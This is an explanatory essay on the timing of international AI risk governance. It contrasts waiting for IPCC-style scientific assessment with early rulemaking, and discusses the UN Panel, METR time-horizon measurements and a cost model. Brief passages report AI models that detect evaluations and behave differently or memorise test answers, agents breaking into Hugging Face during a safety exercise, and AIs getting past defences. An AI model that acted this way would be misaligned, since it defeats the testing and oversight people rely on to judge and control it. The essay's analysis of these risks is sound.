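# Scientific Assessment and the Timing of International AI Risk Governance

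## What is the dispute, and who assesses AI risk for governments?

International AI risk governance consists of the agreements, standards and institutions that governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Most current concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can perform many kinds of tasks. Criminals already use these systems for fraud and to help with cyberattacks. Other harms are less certain but could be far worse. General-purpose AI could help novices make biological weapons. It could also lead to loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

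Governments disagree about when to set international rules for AI risks. One option is to wait for a scientific assessment, a structured review in which experts summarize existing research to inform policy but do no new research. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take years. The other option is to start making rules while the evidence is still incomplete.

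Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026, described nearly the same dilemma in its first report. Neither group tells governments which mistake is worse. That depends on how bad each mistake would be and how easily it could be undone, and people who fully accept the dilemma still disagree about which mistake is worse.

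### Three questions that people run together

Some of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether science should inform the rules, whether it has to come before them, and who decides what the scientists study.

Governments largely agree that science should inform the rules. The General Assembly set up the UN Panel by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United States later objected to the Panel, but its representative's complaint was that the UN had overstepped its mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

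The dispute is about whether governments should wait for an authoritative scientific assessment of AI risk before agreeing on international rules. The strong form of the assessment-first position is that no rules should be adopted until that assessment exists. The weak form is only that the assessment should inform the rules. The early-action position is that governments should agree on some international measures before the science is settled. This contradicts the strong form but is compatible with the weak one. For example, governments could sign an agreement on reporting AI incidents this year, base it on the best assessment available, and revise it when a better one comes out. People who hold the weak form and people who favor early action may therefore want the same treaty, even if they sound like opponents.

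In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a shared, science-based picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action". They also argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. This is probably the weak form of the assessment-first position, but their three recommendations all concern how to organise assessments. They do not recommend that governments hold back rules in the meantime.

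António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, leans towards acting sooner. At the launch of the UN Panel's report on 1 July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the press release, he urged leaders to use the shared evidence to act together "and without delay" (United Nations, 2026). So he too wanted governments to have the science, but he thought a report that the Panel itself called preliminary was enough to start on.

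The strong form leaves open what would count as the assessment having arrived. If a report from a recognised body is enough, the wait may already be over. If experts have to reach confident conclusions, it could last a very long time, because they can complete an assessment and still find the science unsettled. The UN Panel listed several matters on which it cannot yet draw such conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs, the actual extent to which AI helps non-state actors misuse biology, and whether existing governance instruments work. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described experts who looked at the same evidence and disagreed about whether severe risks were decades away or a few years off.

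Agenda-setting means deciding which risks experts and officials study and discuss, and in what order, before anyone negotiates a rule. It is a separate issue from timing, because a government might be content to wait for an assessment and still object to one that covers only the most advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues wrote that a narrow scope could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, while a broad one would slow the work and might lead the United Kingdom or the United States to complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (roughly, helping developing countries acquire AI skills and computing power) as a "core issue", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. This was a request about the agenda, which China could make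 whether or not it wanted rules to wait.

### How experts put an assessment together

The IPCC is the best example of how a scientific assessment can take years. It assesses published literature and uses defined language to grade how certain each finding is (IPCC, 2024); it does not run experiments.

Work starts with scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau (its elected leadership) nominate experts, and the people the Bureau selects draft an outline. Member governments then agree on what the report will cover and decide whether to go ahead, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. *new assessment cycle*, a scholarly account of scoping, treats the outline as a product of political as well as scientific relations.

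Next, the secretariat invites governments and relevant organisations to nominate authors. Nominations alone take roughly three months, according to *order of scientific assessment*, a study of the IPCC's working practices. The chosen authors form a team for each chapter. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, says the teams compile and evaluate findings that others have already published, if possible in scientific journals.

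In outside review, experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft at the same time, and the authors have to answer each comment in writing. Finally, governments send written comments on the Summary for Policymakers, the short version for officials (IPCC, 2024).

The IPCC is unusual because governments approve its summary. Delegates from up to 195 governments go through it line by line with the scientists in a plenary session. They also accept the longer underlying report, but do not negotiate its text in the same way.

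Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process typically takes five to seven years. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, gives six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES, its counterpart on biodiversity. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes the length to the layers in the procedure. Governments, the leadership they appoint, and experts all have separate roles, and someone has to coordinate them. The approval session lasts only days, so most of the time must go into nominating, drafting and reviewing. Those stages are presumably slower, though, because participants know that every government will read every line of the summary.

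Governments thus take part in scoping, nominations, later review and approval, while experts alone weigh the evidence and draft the report. The process is slow, but long review helps the finished report stand up to scientific scrutiny, as Oweke notes, and governments that have approved a text find it easier to build into their own policies.

For AI, the same procedure would mean a long delay between a change in AI systems and an authoritative assessment of it (the assessment lag). UN negotiators recognized this early, and their first draft called for "timely and adaptive outputs". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) noted that this was a major departure from most scientific panels, which work in slow-moving fields.

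### From Bletchley to Geneva

The two main AI assessments grew out of separate processes, one at a series of summits and one at the UN.

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. With support from 28 countries and the European Union (EU), it commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second edition followed in February 2026.

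The UN process also began in 2023, when Guterres convened a temporary expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara writes that its members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international conversation and concluded that the talks needed a factual basis grounded in science. Their final report, in 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process."

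The General Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. It appointed the UN Panel's 40 members, by a recorded vote, for a three-year term that began on 12 February 2026. In March the members elected two co-chairs: Bengio, who thus leads both assessments, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The UN Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its reports inform the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental meeting whose first substantive session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

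### What the two AI bodies may do

Neither the UN Panel nor the Global Dialogue can set rules or enforce standards. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, asks the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs as it sees fit, all based on existing research. The Dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days a year to compare practices and discuss cooperation. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

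Their subjects differ a good deal. The UN Panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general, from farming and jobs to human rights and child safety. The General Assembly confined it to the non-military domain, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI and, in the 2026 edition, only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, and presented the narrower focus as a complement to the UN Panel's work.

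The bodies also differ from the IPCC, and from each other, in how much say governments get.

| Step | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree on the outline | The General Assembly set the field; the Panel picks topics within it | The mandate came from the Bletchley summit; the 2026 team narrowed the focus after consultation |
| Authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate experts | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | The UK government chose the chair, who leads a team of over 30 writers |
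| Outside review | Experts first, then experts and governments together | The resolution requires none; the Panel may consult outside experts informally | Subject experts first, then nominees of over 30 countries and organisations, senior advisers, industry and civil society |
| Final say | Governments, line by line on the summary | Panel members, by broad consensus | The writing team, under the chair |
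| Usual interval | Five to seven years | One year | About one year so far |

Negotiators disagreed over how independent the UN Panel should be from governments. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, while countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. The negotiators settled on a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own procedures.

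This is nearly the reverse of what Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024. They wanted the UN to run a slow process with governments deeply involved, much like the IPCC's, and a separate institution to publish a fast, independent yearly report on advanced AI. They feared a UN process led only by scientists would dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy of government involvement. The arrangement governments chose is closer to the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues doubted this model would suit AI, partly because radiation science is comparatively stable.

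Proponents of the assessment-first position should say what they mean by "authoritative". At the IPCC, it means that governments have agreed to the wording of the summary. By that standard, neither AI body has produced an authoritative assessment or has a procedure for producing one, so the wait for rules has no foreseeable end. If "authoritative" means that recognised independent experts wrote the report and stand behind it, both bodies have produced such an assessment, and the wait may already be over.

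Resolution 79/325 does not commit governments to wait for the UN Panel to report before making rules, and it does not schedule any rules either. The closest thing to a negotiation will come with the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, for which the UN Panel will write its next annual report. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the UN General Assembly may also decide whether the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

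## Why might scientific assessment need to come before international rules?

There are four main arguments for doing the science first. Rivals may need shared facts before they can bargain. Rules written too early may aim at the wrong thing and be hard to undo. Countries with little AI expertise may need an independent source before they can negotiate as equals. And public fear and company claims may be bad guides to what matters most. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others. All four are decent arguments for getting better information, but it is less clear whether any of them is an argument for waiting to make rules.

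### Rivals need shared facts to bargain

Suppose two rival governments are considering a limit on AI development. Each would give something up, so each has to believe that the danger is real and threatens them both. Neither will take the other's word for this, since either could exaggerate the danger to slow the other down. But both might believe an assessment that scientists from both countries helped write.

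Pouget and colleagues think governments need a shared understanding of the science before they agree on international rules, but add that it does not guarantee cooperation. They also see value in the process of drafting an assessment, because the people who take part also work in other negotiations and on national policy.

Climate science is the usual precedent. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, traces the IPCC back to meetings of scientists in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. The IPCC began in 1988, and in 1995 it reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". Once governments have approved the IPCC's view of the science, delegates to the UN climate talks usually do not question it, as Geden (2025) notes. That presumably leaves them more time to negotiate who should do what. The UN hopes for something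 similar with AI. The UN Panel's objective is to provide "the basis for international cooperation", according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025).

AI may not work like climate, though. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes the definition of AI risk as "a new arena for international competition". Nuclear weapons have a blast yield that anyone can measure, and climate change has agreed indicators, but nobody can convince everyone that the greatest danger from AI is mass unemployment, or discrimination, or a takeover by superintelligent machines. If the essay is right, putting assessment first would only make governments start bargaining earlier, over what the experts should study. Pouget and colleagues partly agree, describing the effects of AI as harder to measure and predict than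 those of climate change, and more deeply entangled in geopolitics.

Rivals have also recently agreed on something without a joint assessment. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. This requires some shared facts, but not many.

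Distrust between governments is an obstacle too, alongside missing science. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Two governments can agree with everything in a scientific report and still suspect each other of planning to cheat.

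An incident channel is an easy agreement to make, since neither country has to slow its AI development to take part. The argument for establishing shared facts first is stronger for agreements that require greater sacrifices. A government will want much better evidence before it stops its companies from training a new model than before it agrees to answer calls about incidents.

### Early rules may aim at the wrong thing

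The argument for putting scientific assessment first is that experts do not yet know what a good rule should target and that governments would struggle to correct a bad one.

There is good evidence for the premise about targets. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites a Biden administration executive order that required developers to report the results of certain safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governments use computing power as a proxy for danger because danger is hard to measure. Some researchers defend this proxy if governments use it well. Others think it is so poor that governments should drop it, and still others would use it only in combination with measures that are closer to the actual risk. If the critics are right, a treaty built around 10²⁶ operations would burden some harmless models and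 miss some dangerous ones.

The EU's AI Act already requires the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but Bommasani points out that scientists have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

People also draw different lessons from the same accident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes recent incidents of this sort mostly to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. If that is correct, rules on how companies isolate and monitor their systems would help more than limits on what the systems can do. It would be useful to know whether it is correct before signing a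 treaty, because otherwise the isolation rules could give false comfort.

The premise about correcting bad rules is weaker. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, said in an interview translated by Pekingnology that lawmaking has to be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", and so tends to lag behind technology. Treaties are presumably slower still, and countries that had signed a bad one might need years to renegotiate it. But if rules take years to write, that is also a reason to start before the assessment is finished. Xue also thinks "advance preparation is essential".

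The case for waiting also depends on how hard a rule would be to reverse. If governments agree to report AI incidents but choose the wrong definition of an incident, they can change it the following year and will have lost little. They would lose far more by dismantling data centers and later deciding that this was a mistake. The worry about premature rules is therefore a reason to hold back on measures that are hard to reverse, but not on provisional ones that are easy to correct, especially if the agreement sets a date for revising them.

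### Could researchers reach consensus sooner?

If experts disagree about what to target, one response is to help them agree faster, as Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, proposes. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence built up over time. Many people produce evidence about AI, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available. But when he wrote, before the UN Panel was formed, he knew of no established process for getting AI scientists to agree on questions that matter for policy.

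He proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He would borrow the IPCC's practice of having authors talk until they agree instead of voting. NeurIPS could start small, with a standing working group, a track for papers that survey scientists' views or reconcile conflicting studies, and debates at the conference.

AI researchers disagree widely. Some expect AI to displace all human labor by 2027, while others think it will be an important but normal technology. Bommasani argues that this need not prevent a scientific assessment, because climate scientists disagreed vehemently too, and people who disagree on the big questions can often agree on how to measure something. For example, experts dispute how dangerous it is to release AI models openly, but they broadly agree that the thing to measure is marginal risk, the risk a model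 adds to what people could already do without it.

This answer seems right for narrow technical questions, such as which tests of a model to trust. It is less convincing for questions about how AI will develop, because no current measurement can settle them.

Where scientists meet has also become a problem. According to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, the China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese scientific organizations shunned NeurIPS in 2026 after the conference refused papers from certain Chinese scholars, and barred them from peer review, because of US sanctions. A consensus formed without many of China's scientists might still be good science, but it would be much less useful for persuading the Chinese government.

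In a footnote, Bommasani acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and that governments can and do set important policy without consulting scientists. He proposes pursuing evidence and consensus "aggressively" so that policymakers can draw on them. That would shorten any wait for scientific agreement, but he takes no position on whether rules should wait for it.

### Most countries cannot check the claims themselves

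The UN Panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models or to take a meaningful part in governing them, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Hardware is even more concentrated, with the United States holding 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holding 15%.

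A delegate from one of the other countries therefore has to rely on what the two leading powers or the companies say about AI. An independent assessment would give every delegation the same document to start from. Without it, countries could sign rules whose effects they cannot judge, or reject good rules because they do not trust whoever proposed them.

Finlay (2026) makes this case most directly in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and co-led a session at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. She contrasts the G7 summit of June 2026, where heads of state met technology executives, with the UN Panel, whose researchers come from different disciplines and regions. She calls investment in an international scientific consensus "an important first step", and compares current AI policy to regulating road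 safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car.

The comparison is good, but an agreed speed limit is already a rule. Much of what Finlay's other example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, produces is also rules. Governments set it up in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with one global framework, and accident rates fell dramatically over time. Finlay does not claim that governments first waited for a scientific assessment of flying. She wanted the Geneva meeting to produce a commitment to building consensus, and she wanted closer links between the UN Panel and the national institutes that test AI models. Governments could do both while they negotiate.

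The argument also assumes that the assessment will be independent of the companies, which is only partly true. The UN Panel's members serve independently, but they review existing research, and existing safety tools often depend on the limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Pouget and colleagues share this worry and suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, remove the sensitive parts and pass the rest to scientists. They also mention proposals for getting companies to supply accurate information, including reporting requirements.

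If assessors need a reporting requirement to see what is happening inside AI companies, at least one rule has to come before the assessment. This is awkward for the strong form of the assessment-first position, which holds that all rules should wait. The requirement could be national instead of international, but few countries have frontier AI companies to apply it to. The countries that most need an independent assessment would have to persuade the United States and China to collect the data.

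### Fear and company claims are poor guides to priorities

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". 陈 (2026) reported in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, an article for China's *Global Times*, that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called such warnings irresponsible. Neither statement is a scientific assessment, since Coxon was describing what people in his industry believe and Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers buy. A government would choose its priorities poorly if it based them on whichever statement it had heard most recently.

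At an event in New York on 21 September, several members of the UN Panel answered a reporter's question about Coxon and others like him, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said it was important to invest in the science and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk as either existential or unimportant, when the truth is "far more nuanced". Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He asked for "a global rational discussion", including about how severe the risks are.

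The *Global Times* ran a headline that UN experts had refuted the AI "doomsday theory", which is a stronger claim than anything the three experts are quoted as saying. They criticized how people talk about catastrophe, but did not claim that it was impossible or even unlikely. They also did not ask for rules to be delayed.

Bengio takes the risks seriously. At another event during the same General Assembly session, he discussed alignment, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He said it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through our defenses if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

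A careful assessment is probably a better guide than headlines, but it can understate extreme risks. Bommasani concedes that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, often gives priority to quantified expected outcomes because its authors can agree on them, and that this may lead it to downplay extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Pouget and colleagues report a related accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. A government that won't act on a risk until experts agree about it may therefore take longest to act on the worst risks.

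There is little exaggeration about some other harms, so a government does not need a calmer public debate before it acts on them. One example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the UN Panel reported is circulating more often.

### The missing premise

Here is roughly how the strong form would have to go:

1. Rules work better when good evidence supports them.
2. An authoritative assessment will give governments much better evidence than they have now.
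3. Waiting for it will do less harm than acting on today's evidence, or governments can repair the harm afterwards.
4. **So:** governments should agree on no international rules until the assessment arrives.

The four arguments support the first two premises. They support only one side of the comparison in the third, because they show how early rules could go wrong but not what happens in the meantime without rules. A reader can therefore agree with everything Pouget and colleagues, Bommasani and Finlay write about the value of science and still want a treaty this year.

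António Guterres made a similar argument when the UN Panel published its report. According to The Straits Times, he said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," but added that "the cost of waiting is rising".

The third premise could be true for some risks and false for others. If an AI tool unfairly rejects job applicants, courts can order compensation and the company can fix or withdraw the tool. These remedies do not undo all of the harm, but waiting a few years for better evidence would not be catastrophic. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, or humans lose control of a powerful system, the harm may be irreversible. People who want all rules to wait would need to explain why the same policy suits both cases.

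Assessment lag is also a problem for the second premise, because governments could wait several years for a very good assessment of systems that are obsolete by the time it arrives.

### Does anyone want to wait for years?

It is hard to find an official or scholar in any country who openly says that international rules should wait years for a professional assessment. Those who come closest to saying so tend to want some measures now.

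Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, may come closest to arguing that scientific assessment should precede international rules. Shortly after the US–China summit, he proposed that the two countries begin with a common understanding of new AI risks and build trust from there, arguing that the risks of superintelligence change too fast for governments to write comprehensive rules all at once. The South Korean correspondent 최 summarized the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

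This is a weaker form of the assessment-first position, since Liu set no waiting period. He wanted the two countries to work out common criteria for when developers should slow or stop training a model, and a minimum framework for managing risk that would survive even if their rivalry got worse. The institute also called for closer supervision of leading AI companies.

Other Chinese figures are further from this position. Xue Lan said that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, whereas now one can arrive "like a tsunami". He also co-wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks with Stuart Russell, who described it as a call for "strict regulation by governments", according to SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that it was necessary to regulate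 AI development, and asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the source of that quotation, and MIRI campaigns on AI risk, so it had a reason to collect encouraging remarks. But China has also acted before the science was settled. Its binding rules for public generative AI services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. This evidence doesn't establish what China would accept in a treaty, but it makes it unlikely that Beijing objects in principle to regulating under uncertainty.

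In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, the Hong Kong-based philosopher Brian Wong (2026) recommends that the two countries assess risks jointly, coordinate against malicious users of AI and expand academic exchanges. He treats assessment as one part of cooperation and does not require it to come before the other two.

The Bloomberg editorial sees no expert consensus behind predictions of extinction and says the evidence so far argues for "prudence more than panic". Despite this skepticism, it wants Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence, and to clarify who is liable when a model causes harm. These are national measures, but the editorial recommends them on the existing evidence rather than waiting for more.

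Pouget and colleagues describe a worry in the Global South about missing out on AI. This worry could make low-income countries reluctant to sign rules that focus on the risks of advanced systems. A scientific assessment might not change their reasons, because a country can still think after reading it that the treaty addresses somebody else's problem.

The strong form may have more supporters than the public record suggests. A government that would prefer no rules can ask for more evidence without ever saying how much would be enough.

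## What does waiting for the science cost, and when is it still reasonable?

Governments that wait for a scientific assessment risk whatever harm occurs in the meantime. If little changes while the experts work, that risk is low. People who favor early action expect a great deal to change, because AI systems improve faster than anyone can assess them. This is a strong reason to expect that an assessment will be out of date when it arrives, but governments need a separate reason to think that an out-of-date assessment is dangerous.

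### How far AI moves during one assessment

Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every T months, and that the assessment lag is L months. During the lag the measure grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

because L/T is the number of doublings that fit into the lag. If the lag is 12 months and the doubling time is 4 months, three doublings fit and the measure grows 8-fold. If the doubling time is 7 months, about 1.7 doublings fit and it grows about 3.3-fold.

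According to the UN Panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Just before each yearly report comes out, governments may therefore be relying on evidence about systems that could complete such tasks only a third to an eighth as long as those current systems can complete.

The formula only works for something that can keep doubling, which rules out most test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the UN Panel, so their scores have almost no room left to rise. This is one reason people who argue from the speed of AI progress usually cite a measure called the time horizon.

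### What a time horizon is

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled, paid professionals take to complete them. It then gives each task to an AI model several times. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take humans longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

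A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

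The original estimate was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the horizon would grow 17-fold during a one-year lag. But relying on the 89-day figure would be unwise, because the older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

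Even so, the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lag calculation uses only the doubling time, so most disputes about whether a particular model's horizon is five hours or ten don't affect it. METR may have timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

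### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Only 31 tasks in the January collection would take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated".

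With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis make a big difference. In March, METR (2026) measured their effect on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours. The horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change favored the model, but it made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimate. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

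METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help for a while, but they are expensive to build and few people have time to complete them, and METR may have to keep adding longer ones.

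The trend may not continue for the six years or so that an assessment on the IPCC's model might take. If it did, the horizon would grow about 1,250-fold with a doubling time of seven months and about 262,000-fold with a doubling time of four months. From a starting point of 16 hours, AI systems would end up completing tasks that take a person about ten years of work in the first case and about two thousand years in the second.

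Neither figure means much. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback along the way. Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, predicted that this would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. We can safely conclude from a six-year extrapolation only that hardly anyone would still use the systems described in the finished assessment.

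### An old dilemma

In its July 2026 statement of the evidence dilemma, the UN Panel warned that by the time the evidence for consequential decisions about AI exists, "it might be too late to make them". The Panel attributes this to the speed of AI development and to problems with safety testing. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems. Some models have memorized the answers to public tests. Others may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result hard to interpret.

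The Panel concluded that the dilemma was "serious but not insurmountable", because these problems have partial remedies, such as more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. If so, governments could shorten L by paying for better measurement.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission that, in the early years of the motor car, thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

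Some AI systems become hard to change much sooner than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can alter or withdraw it within a day. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download them, and the company can no longer revoke access, monitor use, or step in when someone misuses the model. A government that wants to influence the release of weights must therefore act beforehand, even if the evidence is incomplete.

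Officials who regulate in ignorance will make mistakes, so Collingridge wanted them to favor decisions they could easily correct and technologies that stay flexible, rather than simply regulate earlier. This advice helps both sides of the AI dispute, because it counts against both a rigid treaty based on guesses and letting companies make irreversible choices while everyone waits for a report.

### A simple model of the choice

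The following model is only an illustration. The numbers are invented and say nothing about the actual size of any AI risk.

Suppose governments can act now at a cost of C. This prevents a loss of D, which would otherwise occur with probability p. They can also wait for research that will reveal whether the danger is real. If it is not, they have saved C. If it is, they pay C at that point, but a share r of D has become unavoidable. So:

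- Acting now costs C.
- Waiting costs p(rD + C) on average.

Waiting is cheaper if

r < C(1 − p) / (pD)

The top of the fraction, C(1 − p), is what governments can expect to save by not paying for a needless rule. The bottom, pD, is the loss they can expect if they never act. The larger the expected loss is relative to the expected saving, the less damage governments can accept while they wait.

Let C = 10 and D = 1,000.

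| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Waiting is cheaper if the unavoidable share (r) is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |

If the probability of the loss is 10%, governments should wait only if less than 9% of the loss would become unavoidable in the meantime. At 1%, the expected loss is the same as the cost of acting, so the rule is barely worth adopting at all, and governments can wait unless nearly all of the loss would become unavoidable.

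Two people can thus agree about the cost of a rule, the size of the catastrophe and the length of the wait, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely. Many disagreements about timing are probably disagreements about p, and more discussion of how fast AI is moving won't resolve them.

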